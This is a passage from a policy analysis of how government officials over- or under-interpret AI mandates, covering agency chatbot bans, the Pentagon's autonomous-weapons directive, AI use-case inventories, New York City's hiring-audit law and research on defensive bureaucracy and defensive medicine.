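Agriculture's ban went further beyond its grounds. The department had assessed the risk of ChatGPT alone, but it banned third-party generative AI tools in general. OpenAI also disputed the relevance of a vulnerability cited in the assessment. Veterans Affairs similarly went beyond its existing rule, which barred staff from putting sensitive data into unapproved systems. It made commercial chatbots unavailable on its network, so staff couldn't use them there even on public documents. Both departments could defend the wider rule as easier to enforce. There's no record of either telling staff that the law required the wider rule, so these are better described as broad choices than as misreadings.

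Other agencies had just as little guidance and chose differently. The State Department allowed generative AI tools with unclassified information, and the Education Department conditionally approved public ones. Homeland Security approved four public tools, including ChatGPT, for staff who took training and used only public information. In 2025 it restricted commercial tools and directed staff to an internal chatbot instead.

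### Directive 3000.09 and the ban that wasn't there

Better evidence of a real misreading comes from the military. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It covers, among other things, weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review some of these weapons twice in addition to the usual checks, once before formal development and once before fielding. Weapons that defend bases and ships, and non-lethal systems, are exempt from the extra reviews.

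Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He added that it doesn't cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments.

Officials said little at the time about whether people inside the department had taken the directive for a ban. The department's announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department and the security environment. Horowitz told reporters that the timing was due to a requirement to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

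After leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz wrote more frankly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that "many believed that autonomous weapon systems were prohibited" there, and that this misunderstanding alone made updating the directive worthwhile. He also called it a myth that the directive restricted research and experimentation, or that it required a "human in the loop" whenever a weapon used force.

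The myth that the directive requires a human in the loop shows how a small change of wording can make a mandate stricter. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and never uses the phrase "in the loop." Horowitz imagines a missile that a commander authorizes and an operator launches, after which it finds its own target and can't be recalled. The missile could meet the requirement because humans exercised judgment before the launch, but an official who believed that someone had to be in the loop would probably reject it.

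Outside analysts had noticed the confusion too. Before the update, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A writer at Lawfare, a national security publication, described a "widespread misperception" inside and outside the department that the directive bans the development of certain weapons.

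It is much less clear what the misreading stopped. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Program managers may have thought such weapons were forbidden and never proposed any. But the review applies only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, and Breaking Defense noted that in 2023 even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experimental, so there would have been no reviews even if everyone had understood the policy. Horowitz says the myths are holding the department back, but he doesn't name a program that they delayed.

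Horowitz is defending a directive that his own office rewrote, and he wants the military to adopt more autonomy. But he also admitted that colleagues had misunderstood a policy his office was responsible for, which would be an unflattering thing to make up. It would be odd to dismiss his testimony, but nobody has backed it up by publishing an internal rule that cites the directive as a ban.

The confusion may have continued after the update. In June 2026 Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That article describes a "natural reading" of the directive in which the US military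 doesn't currently authorize the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapons. This may fairly describe what senior officials have approved so far, but a program manager could easily hear it as a prohibition.

### What agencies told GAO and OPM

In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officials at 10 of 12 agencies said existing federal policy "may not account for or could present obstacles to" adopting generative AI. This figure isn't proof of overinterpretation, because it combines officials who think the rules are out of date with officials who think the rules stand in the way.

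The officials also complained about the rules themselves, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and buying IT. Veterans Affairs officials said that privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies. Officials at five agencies said strict data security requirements may prevent generative AI research in some areas of their work. GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs reported delays in getting commercial tools through FedRAMP, more than a year after Biden asked for a faster process. These obstacles could come from the rules or from agencies reading them too strictly. GAO collected the officials' views but didn't check their readings against the rules, so its findings don't show which.

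GAO's sample also has a gap. It includes only agencies that had publicly reported generative AI projects, so it would have missed any agency that was too cautious to have one. Social Security, for example, is not among the 12. In the 11 that file inventories, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Energy and Veterans Affairs already had some in 2023, and GSA, which reported none in the year of its block, had some by 2024. So the blocks on public chatbots didn't stop agencies from starting official projects, although 159 of the 282 were still being considered, purchased or developed. The inventories also leave out employees who wanted to try a chatbot briefly and couldn't.

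In August 2026, OPM complained that agencies were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. This is more direct evidence, because it is an official statement that agencies read an AI mandate too strictly. OPM's interpretation of the mandate is credible because it consulted OMB, but it didn't say how many agencies got it wrong.

OPM also wants more AI in hiring and is adding AI features to USA Staffing and the other hiring systems it offers agencies, so it would have a reason to call an agency overcautious even if the agency had read OMB's memo correctly and preferred to be careful. The public inventories offer a partial check. If agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, nearly all the hiring tools they list should have that label.

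### Two health departments, one definition

Agencies must identify the high-impact uses in their AI inventories. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which 445, or 12 percent, are high-impact. In 2024, agencies put about 16 percent of their uses into the equivalent Biden-era categories. Total uses more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, so the number in these categories rose while their share fell.

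The agencies differ very widely, which the total does not show. The table combines Government Executive's counts with the shares in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services).

| Agency | AI uses in 2025 | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | about 113 | 36% |
| HHS | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
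| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Without Veterans Affairs, the government-wide share would be about 7 percent. NASA's low figure is plausible because much of its AI probably processes scientific data. HHS's is harder to explain, because OMB's definition covers health, safety and access to government programs, and HHS runs Medicare, looks after migrant children who arrive without their parents, and funds medical training. HHS labeled two uses high-impact. It accepted that 13 more were presumed high-impact but decided that they fell outside the definition.

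Some of those decisions are defensible. The department's refugee office uses a Palantir system to extract details about parents from the free text that border officials send when they separate a family. In 2024 the department classed the system as safety-impacting, but it now says the system is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for any decision. Officials used to track this information by hand, and inconsistently, so the tool may well make gaps easier to notice. Quinn Anex-Ries replies that there is very little room for error when a child has been separated from a parent. An extraction error could give an official a record that looks complete but contains the wrong name.

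Two other cases are more troubling. In 2024 the same office listed a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of released children staff should read first. A very similar entry in 2025 doesn't mention prioritization, and the department says it isn't high-impact. An outsider can't tell whether the tool stopped ranking reports, in which case dropping the label could be right, or whether only the description changed and the tool lost its safeguards along with the label. HHS also plans to have generative AI read essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department didn't even list this as presumed high-impact, though an applicant eliminated in the first cut might reasonably think that the AI was a principal basis for the outcome. The tool isn't in use yet, so there is time to correct the label.

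FedScoop couldn't establish that HHS misclassified anything, and the department didn't answer its questions. Anex-Ries pointed out that the published justifications are two sentences long. Agencies had a practical reason to interpret the definition narrowly, because by April 2026 they had to apply the minimum practices to every high-impact use or stop it. But having that reason doesn't show that any agency acted on it.

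Veterans Affairs could also be the one that got it wrong. Its high-impact list includes summaries of clinical data, which seems right for a department that runs hospitals, and a voice bot for its call centers. The bot could be a principal basis for a significant decision if it determines how soon a veteran in crisis reaches a person, but not if it only tells callers the opening hours. The two departments do different work, so their shares should differ, but probably not by a factor of more than a hundred. At least one of them has probably misunderstood what OMB meant.

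### New York City's hiring law

According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion has had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes, races and ethnicities.

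The city council wrote the law to cover tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then defined that phrase as relying on the tool alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. So an employer whose software steers recruiters toward some candidates but rejects nobody by itself can post nothing and still be within the rules. That employer isn't underinterpreting its mandate, because the city had already narrowed it.

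Employers covered by New York City's AI hiring law don't seem to have much to fear from enforcement. The New York State Comptroller audited the city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The staff had a workbook for judging violations and access to the city's technology office, but used neither. DLA Piper advises employers on complying with laws like this and has a reason to play up the risk, but the numbers come from the Comptroller.

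These 32 companies had at least posted something. Less is known about the employers that posted nothing, because outsiders can't tell from a missing posting whether a company has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some other employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. The law doesn't forbid the tools, so a company that dropped them because it thought they were illegal overinterpreted it. A company that dropped them to avoid paying for an audit or publishing the results understood the law correctly. In either case, the weakly enforced law seems to have put off some cautious employers while having little effect on careless ones.

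The city's own agencies have done no better with AI rules in general. In 2023 State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli criticized their "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, according to his follow-up, the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. It had definitions, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a steering committee, but no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, which left agencies very little to overinterpret, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

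### How strong the evidence is

The claim that officials turn AI mandates into bans rests on Pahlka's anecdote, Horowitz's account of the Pentagon and OPM's account of federal hiring. All three come from well-placed people who want the government to use more AI, and none includes a count or a copy of the rule at issue. The documented blocks don't support the claim, because the officials cited other grounds and mostly acted before there was a mandate. Overinterpretation probably happens, since it's unlikely that all three accounts are mistaken, but they don't show how often.

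Underinterpretation is better documented than overinterpretation, with inventories, percentages and an audit that checked the same documents twice, but people have also looked for it much harder. Agencies must publish their high-impact uses, auditors look for missing safeguards, and advocacy groups read the results, while no one has to publish a list of the pilots they refused. Even if the two errors were equally common, underinterpretation would probably still be better documented.

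A better study would start with one mandate and every organization it binds, including those with no AI projects, rather than with complaints. Researchers would collect each organization's internal rules from before the mandate and from a year after it. They would exclude rules that predate the mandate, since those can't be misreadings of it. That step would have removed most of the ChatGPT blocks. Two people working separately would then compare the remaining rules with the mandate clause by clause and mark omissions as well as additions. To tell misreadings from deliberate choices, they would also ask whoever wrote each rule which clause required it, before showing them the text.

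Researchers could investigate the gap between Veterans Affairs and HHS with a different, inexpensive test. They could write short descriptions of twenty tools, such as a call-center bot and an essay scorer, and ask officials at a dozen agencies to classify each under OMB's definition. Because the officials would all classify the same tools, any disagreement would come from how they read the definition. OPM's memo also makes a before-and-after comparison possible. If agencies were treating all AI in hiring as high-impact, many hiring tools should carry that label in the 2025 inventory and lose it in the next one. If few carried it in 2025, agencies were either less cautious than OPM thought or so cautious that they never adopted such tools. To find out which, researchers would have to ask agencies what hiring tools they had considered and dropped.

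## Why officials between the mandate and the work add restrictions

An official can sensibly add a restriction that leaves the agency worse off, because officials and agencies don't gain and lose the same things. Extra restrictions can also come from uncertainty about what a mandate requires, long chains of approval, the wish to have something to show an auditor, and lack of expertise. Most of the research on these causes concerns accident law, employment law or public administration in general, so it applies to AI mandates only by analogy.

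### Unequal blame

Suppose a team wants to run a three-month trial of an AI tool that would bring its agency 100 units of benefit. The trial has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident, such as a leak of personal data, that would do the agency 1,000 units of harm. The average harm is therefore 10 units, which leaves a net benefit of 90, so the agency should approve the trial.

The official who has to sign faces different payoffs. A successful trial brings a little credit, worth 2, while an incident would bring reprimands, lost promotions and months of explaining, a loss of 500. At a 1 percent chance of an incident, the average loss is 5, which exceeds the credit by 3, so the official refuses. With these numbers, the agency would want any trial with up to a 10 percent chance of an incident, but the official would approve only those below 0.4 percent.

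Instead of refusing, the official can require an extra round of review. That might cut the chance of an incident to 0.2 percent and cost the agency 30 in delay and staff time. The official's average loss falls to 1, which makes signing worthwhile for the official, but the agency's gain falls from 90 to 68. The official bears none of the review's cost, which may explain a good deal of gold-plating.

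An official can also have an incentive to underinterpret the mandate. An official might gain 20 from launching a tool and lose only 50 from an incident, because they expect to have changed jobs before anything goes wrong. At a 15 percent chance of an incident, the agency loses 50 on average, but the official still gains 12.5 on average.

OPM describes a similar imbalance in federal hiring, where an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse while others benefit from the faster process. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), whose title abbreviates "cover your ass", provides better evidence from a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. The managers reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, meaning that they passed over the best option for the organization to avoid personal trouble. The average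 was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent reported five or more.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team looked for the cause of an error before looking for the culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors in the survey together explained only about 13 percent of the variation. The managers were also judging their own motives. The researchers think they undercounted defensive decisions, because superiors had to send the survey invitation down the hierarchy and those with something to hide may not have passed it on. But people who felt strongly about such decisions may have been more likely to answer, which could have raised the count.

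The managers' examples suggest that unofficial blame can matter too. Thirty-five percent involved avoiding conflict, and 19 percent involved giving in to superiors. Most managers didn't see legal consequences as an important reason, whereas fear of lawsuits is the usual explanation for defensive medicine. An official who blocks a chatbot may mainly want to avoid conflict at work.

An experiment can show that fear of blame causes defensive decisions, which a survey can't. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gave 315 managers invented scenarios. Managers chose defensively more often when the scenario combined a leader who lacked authenticity with a team that lacked psychological safety, the shared sense that people can admit mistakes without punishment. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety.

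Italy, where people speak of "defensive bureaucracy" and of officials with a phobia of signing, has tried to change the incentives by law. In 2020 the government temporarily stopped holding officials liable for damage to public finances unless they meant to cause it, as Lorenzoni (2023) explains in *Defensive Bureaucracy in Italy*. This protection didn't cover damage from failing to act, so doing nothing became the riskier choice. Lorenzoni thought it too soon to judge the effect, and warned that the change could backfire because Italian law doesn't allow insurance against damage that someone causes on purpose.

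Fear of blame may also be more common than the defensive decisions it is supposed to cause. Lorenzoni cites a 2017 survey in which Italian officials saw a very high risk of being blamed. But when researchers put typical scenarios to procurement managers, only 10 to 20 percent of the choices were defensive. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the market for officials' liability insurance as evidence that the problem exists, but buying insurance shows only that officials are worried, not that they decide any differently.

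Reducing blame also has drawbacks. When Italy's parliament repealed the crime of abuse of office in 2024, supporters said the crime had deterred officials from making decisions and that 80 percent of proceedings ended in dismissal. Magistrates and opposition parties called the repeal a gift to the mafia and corrupt officials, according to Courthouse News.

AI may not attract more blame than other tools. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. Officials may therefore overestimate public anger. However, an official who approves a tool answers mostly to superiors and auditors, who may be less forgiving than the public.

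### Not knowing where the line is

Blame is harder to avoid when nobody knows in advance how much care is enough. Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the standard account, shows that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take too much care or too little.

In a simplified version, an agency chooses how much care to take over an AI tool, counting reviews, tests and paperwork. Each unit of care costs 1. An auditor later decides how much care was necessary, and the agency pays a penalty of 100 if it fell short by any amount. The agency's best guess is that the auditor will require 50 units. The amounts the auditor might require follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on 50, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread.

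The agency gains from adding one more unit of care if that lowers its chance of falling short by more than one percentage point. Its best choice is the amount of care that minimizes the total of care and expected penalty.

| Standard deviation | Best amount of care | Chance of falling short | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard known) | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 2% | 62 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 12% | 85.5 |
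| 40 | 0 | 89% | 89 |

A slightly uncertain agency adds a margin of safety, and the margin grows with uncertainty, up to about 74. But once the standard deviation passes about 30, the best level of care drops suddenly to zero. At a standard deviation of 40, the possible answers are so spread out that no single unit of care lowers the risk by a full percentage point, so the agency does better to take no care and accept the likely penalty. The same vague mandate could therefore make one organization overcautious and lead another, which is more uncertain about what it requires, to give up on complying.

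Harsher penalties lead agencies to take more care without making the standard clearer. If the penalty doubles to 200, the best amount of care rises from 73.5 to 83 when the standard deviation is 20, and from zero to 97 when it is 40. In the second case, an agency that had been taking no care would take nearly twice as much as it expects the auditor to require.

An official can also avoid the problem by forbidding the tool. If the tool is worth 80 to the agency, running it makes sense when the standard deviation is 5 and the total cost is 62, but not when the standard deviation is 20 and the total cost is 85.5. In the second case, an official could decide to forbid the tool without misreading the mandate. Telling staff that the mandate prohibits the tool would be overinterpretation, but telling them that the tool isn't worth the risk because the mandate's requirements are unclear would not.

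The original model is more general. In an earlier working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, the activity benefits the person who does it but may harm others, and the best level for society is x\*. L(x) is the expected harm at level x, and F(x) is the chance that a court finds that level unlawful. L′ and F′ are the rates at which they rise. The person's incentive to go beyond x\* is:

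[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Someone who takes less care may never have to pay for the added harm, which encourages carelessness. They also become more likely to have to pay for all the harm, which encourages caution. People take too little care if the first effect is stronger and too much if the second is. The second effect can be stronger even if courts are right on average and err equally often in each direction, so an agency with perfectly fair auditors might still be too cautious. Risk aversion adds to the caution.

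All this depends on the penalty jumping as soon as someone falls short of the required care. Other legal scholars, Kahan and Grady, object that people should be liable only for harm that the required care would have prevented. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) retells Kahan's example of a cricket ground that should have a ten-foot fence, but a court wrongly demands eleven feet. If the owner must pay only for balls that clear a ten-foot fence but would have been stopped by an eleven-foot one, the ten-foot fence is still cheaper, so the court's mistake produces no extra caution.

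Which of the two kinds of penalty officials face depends on what an investigator asks after an AI incident. The investigator could ask whether the missing review would have caught the problem, or only whether it was missing. Pahlka describes the latter approach in federal software security, where she says appearing to have skimped on precautions matters more than whether they were relevant. If she is right, officials have good reason to add restrictions beyond what the rules require.

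The laboratory experiment in *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) supports the general pattern. Participants took too much care when the standard was slightly unpredictable and too little when it was very unpredictable. Schwartz thought such models had much less practical value because there was hardly any evidence of how often courts err or how people respond. The German managers' lack of interest in legal consequences is another reason to doubt the model, although the model would work just as well if the unknown standard were a boss's opinion.

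Uncertainty can also make a plain ban attractive. Baker and Raskolnikov write in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. A security lead who replaces "appropriate use" with "no use" may be making the same trade for staff who did not ask for it.

*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues, however, that a vague standard can work better than a precise one when the people it covers differ a lot, partly because each forms a different idea of what it requires. A hospital should probably read "appropriate oversight" differently from an office that drafts form letters.

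### Approval in layers

Pahlka uses the term "cascade of rigidity" for what happens to a mandate as it moves down through an organization. Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), the law on securing federal software and data. In her account, FISMA gives teams about 300 security measures, known as controls, to choose from, and a competent team should pick the ones that matter for its system. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can release anything. That can add months or years and takes time away from testing.

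She explains that even a simple website needs signatures from several levels, and generally nobody above the team knows enough to say which controls are relevant, so each signer has to trust a team they may never have met. Compliance officers can point out that if something goes wrong, no one will care why the team skipped controls 210 to 244. Since everyone must agree to accept a risk, any one person can insist on the full list.

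Pahlka is speaking from experience as a former US deputy chief technology officer who has worked with many government software teams, but she names no agency in this example and doesn't count how many teams had to implement every control. She also doesn't compare the security of systems built with and without this practice, so her claim that it makes software less secure rests on her judgment. A compliance officer might describe the example differently.

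Layers of officials can make a rule stricter even if no official is unusually cautious. Suppose five officials in a row each estimate how much care a mandate requires, and their estimates average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Each may raise the requirement passed down to them but not lower it, so the final rule is the highest of the five estimates, which is about 62 on average. With ten officials it would be about 65. If officials could also relax the requirement, the last one's estimate would set the rule, which would average 50. The effect is smaller if officials copy one another.

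Most officials can in principle relax a rule. But an official who removes a safeguard that a colleague wanted becomes responsible for its absence, and adding a safeguard doesn't bring the same responsibility.

Pahlka expected the same thing to happen with AI rules. OMB's draft guidance implied that agencies would have to consider not deploying a tool after negative feedback from the public, and she could imagine cautious officials letting any complaint stop a project. OMB later clarified that negative feedback doesn't automatically end a project. She also feared that chief AI officers would become another approval step. These were predictions, and apart from the "algorithms" rule she gives no example of an AI mandate becoming stricter in this way.

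Many layers of management don't always produce strict rules. HHS has plenty of layers, yet it labeled hardly any of its AI uses high-impact. Layers may amplify whatever officials already have reason to do. The label brings extra work, and an official who leaves it off probably runs little risk of anyone noticing.

### Structures that outsiders can see

Organizations also add rules because rules are visible. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed this idea in a 1992 article on US civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act forbade employers to discriminate but didn't clearly define "discrimination". Employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work.

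Employers responded with things they could point to, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they show attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. Some did improve treatment, but an employer could also set up a grievance procedure and go on discriminating.

Edelman and her colleagues later examined decades of federal discrimination cases and found that judges increasingly took the existence of these structures as a sign of fair treatment. A judge can't easily see why a manager passed someone over, but can see that the company has a grievance procedure. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had a complaints procedure. Employers had thus helped decide what the law required of them, and an employer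 without a procedure now had a good reason to adopt one.

The same could happen with an AI mandate that asks for "appropriate" oversight. One agency might satisfy its auditors by making staff sign a form for every new tool. Other agencies might copy the form, and after a few years an official may believe that OMB requires it. New York City's hiring law offers some evidence that visible compliance can satisfy an enforcer, since city staff passed nearly all the posted bias audits that state auditors later questioned.

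Edelman's theory explains added paperwork better than it explains bans. A committee that approves everything is easy to show to an auditor and restricts nobody. In the terms used for gold-plating, it raises density without raising restrictiveness. Such paperwork may even help an organization underinterpret a mandate, because completed forms can make it look as if someone is checking.

### Telling a small risk from a large one

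In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat about 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. Pahlka recounts that a human-resources employee rejected him in the first round because the programming tools listed on his résumé didn't resemble the generic wording of the job description. When the team intervened, he was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. The Pentagon eventually hired him after increasingly senior officials intervened several times.

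The process kept technical experts out of the early rounds to prevent bias, so the employee could compare two documents but couldn't judge whether Cable was good at the work. Pahlka adds that agencies so rarely let experts assess candidates that many people in government think it is illegal. It is legal, so this is a case of overinterpretation in a field much older than AI.

To see how this affects an AI rule, suppose an official receives 100 proposals with the same gains and losses as in the first example. In 95 of them the chance of an incident is 0.1 percent, and in the other five it is 20 percent. An official who can tell them apart will approve the 95, because the average personal loss of 0.5 on each is less than the gain of 2, and will refuse the five. An official who can't tell them apart sees 100 proposals with an average risk of about 1.1 percent. The average loss is then 5.5, so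 the official refuses them all.

Both officials face the same blame, so only their expertise explains the difference. But lack of expertise can lead to recklessness as easily as overcaution, depending on who gets the blame. An official who couldn't tell the proposals apart and cared only about the agency's interests would sensibly approve all 100, including the five dangerous ones.

Italy's national school of administration, SNA (2024), similarly attributes officials' excessive caution to poor training and confused, constantly changing laws, combined with a clear sense of personal liability. But this is the premise of a research project, not its result. The German survey would be useful evidence, but Artinger and colleagues report the relevant result inconsistently. They write that managers with more experience in their field made fewer defensive decisions, while their regression table shows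 that these managers made more.

In her Senate committee testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024) argued that the results of government AI will depend more on the skill of the people using it than on how tightly rules constrain it. That fits the example of the 100 proposals, where no adjustment to the rule would help an official who can't tell which five are dangerous.

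### Other explanations

An official may also refuse a trial simply because it is dangerous. If the chance of an incident in the first example were 12 percent instead of 1 percent, the agency would lose 20 on average and should refuse too. Worry about data was probably a real reason for many of the ChatGPT blocks, since several of the agencies allowed exceptions or looked for a more secure tool.

The mandate itself may be too strict. Law professor Nicholas Bagley's *Artificial Intelligence in Government Services*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticized the Biden administration's draft rules for requiring public consultation, appeals and opt-outs for AI across all government services. He attributed these requirements to anxiety that the government might do bad things. An official who enforced the drafts as written would have been strict without overinterpreting them.

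Officials may also say no because they lack the staff to review requests carefully. Lack of resources accounted for 13 percent of the German managers' examples of defensive decisions. But when the researchers asked for remedies, 49 percent of the answers were more resources or more information. Managers may have favored these remedies partly because it is easier to ask for a bigger budget than to admit to avoiding an argument.

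Officials may also dislike AI or stand to lose from it. Jen Pahlka said in a ChinaTalk interview that nearly every dysfunctional policy has a constituency that benefits from it. An office that reviews tools has some interest in having a lot to review. The evidence on dislike is mixed. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment with public-sector managers and staff, found prevailing skepticism about using AI for internal management. But when the FDA, the British union for senior civil servants, surveyed 2,000 civil service managers, it found that 72 percent had introduced AI to improve their team's work or wanted to (FDA 2026). The union was arguing that ministers shouldn't blame civil servants for slow progress, so it had a reason to publicize that figure. A manager can also want AI for one team and still block another team's project.

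Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, agrees that a lack of interest in new tools isn't the main obstacle and blames excessive risk management and rigid hierarchies. She and Pahlka both write for the Niskanen Center, so their support for the idea isn't entirely independent.

Enthusiasm can distort judgment as much as dislike can. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* describes a project that supporters kept going even though the tool underperformed. They treated setbacks as learning and praised speed and boldness, which protected the tool from criticism. An official who refused to sign off on the project might have looked like an obstacle to progress.

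A reviewer can't read an official's mind, but the explanations differ in what should make the official relax.

| If the cause is | The official should relax when |
|---|---|
| Unequal blame | A superior accepts responsibility in writing |
| Uncertainty about the standard | Whoever wrote the mandate answers the question |
| Layers of approval | One person gets the power to approve |
| The need for something to show | Auditors say they don't expect it |
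| Lack of expertise | A specialist sorts the proposals by risk |
| A real security concern | A secure version of the tool is available |
| Budget | The office gets more staff |
| Dislike or self-interest | None of these happens to help |

These tests are rough, because causes often combine and a single change can address several of them. OPM's guidance on AI in hiring clarifies the standard, but OPM also promotes it as a "documented, defensible route" to using AI, which offers officials protection from blame. If agencies become less cautious, it will be hard to tell whether the clearer standard or the protection made the difference. Both explanations will look weak if agencies stay as cautious as they were.

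## Measuring how much legitimate work a rule has stopped

To measure what an internal rule has stopped, a reviewer has to count the AI trials that officials refused and estimate how many more staff never proposed because they expected a refusal. A refusal usually leaves an email, but there is no record when an analyst thinks of a trial, remembers the last refusal and moves on to something else. This chilling effect is easy to miss and almost as easy to exaggerate.

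Health researchers have faced the same problem since at least the 1980s in trying to measure how much of what doctors do comes from fear of malpractice suits. Their answers range from almost every doctor being affected to almost no money being at stake, depending largely on how they measured it.

*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) describes two forms of defensive medicine, assurance and avoidance. Assurance means ordering tests and procedures that do the patient little or no good but lower the doctor's legal risk. Avoidance means declining risky patients or procedures. An official who adds a review to a harmless AI trial is practicing assurance, and one who refuses the trial is practicing avoidance. Avoidance is harder to measure because, unlike an unnecessary scan, an operation that nobody offered doesn't appear on a bill.

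### What doctors say they do

The best-known survey of defensive medicine was done in Pennsylvania in 2003. David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues wrote to a random sample of 1,333 doctors in the six specialties that pay the most for liability insurance, and 824 replied, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005). Ninety-three percent of the doctors said they practiced defensive medicine, and 92 percent said they ordered extra tests or referrals, according to Fox News' *Doctors' malpractice fears hurt health care*. When the researchers asked about the most recent defensive act, unneeded scans and X-rays were by far the most common answer.

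The 93 percent is a share of doctors, though, and includes those who practice defensively only now and then. The share of decisions that are defensive is much smaller. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28 percent of doctors' orders, and 13 percent of costs, were judged at least partly defensive. A clinical review titled *Defensive Medicine* puts the purely defensive share of inpatient costs at 2.9 percent, with another 10.1 percent "somewhat defensive".

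A broad definition also raises the figure. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine* reports a survey of 210 doctors, 199 of whom counted as practicing "positive" defensive medicine, which means doing more than they otherwise would. The definition included practices many patients would call good care, such as keeping fuller records and explaining procedures in more detail for legal protection, which 187 of the doctors did. Only 92, or 44 percent, said they ordered extra tests for legal protection.

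Survey results also depend on whom researchers ask and when. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* (2005) explains that Studdert chose Pennsylvania because malpractice claims and rising premiums had hit it especially hard, and that he ran the survey shortly after several insurers had left the state. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (2012), Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues surveyed 889 specialists in eight fields, and 60 percent reported practicing defensively. The equivalent mistake with an AI rule would be to survey only data scientists, a month after they lost access to the chatbot, and apply the result to the whole agency.

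The hardest problem is that the doctors are explaining their own motives. A doctor may order a scan for fear of a lawsuit, but also because the patient wants it, the hospital gets paid for it, colleagues all do it and it might find something. A doctor who is asked about lawsuits will remember that reason. Fear of lawsuits is also a more comfortable explanation than money, and doctors who want lower insurance premiums have a reason to give it. The survey can't show how many of those scans the doctors would have ordered anyway.

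The survey answers were still useful for showing where to look, even if they were a poor guide to the size of the effect. The Pennsylvania doctors pointed to diagnostic tests, and a later study of military hospitals found the largest effect in diagnostic testing.

### What doctors do when the legal risk changes

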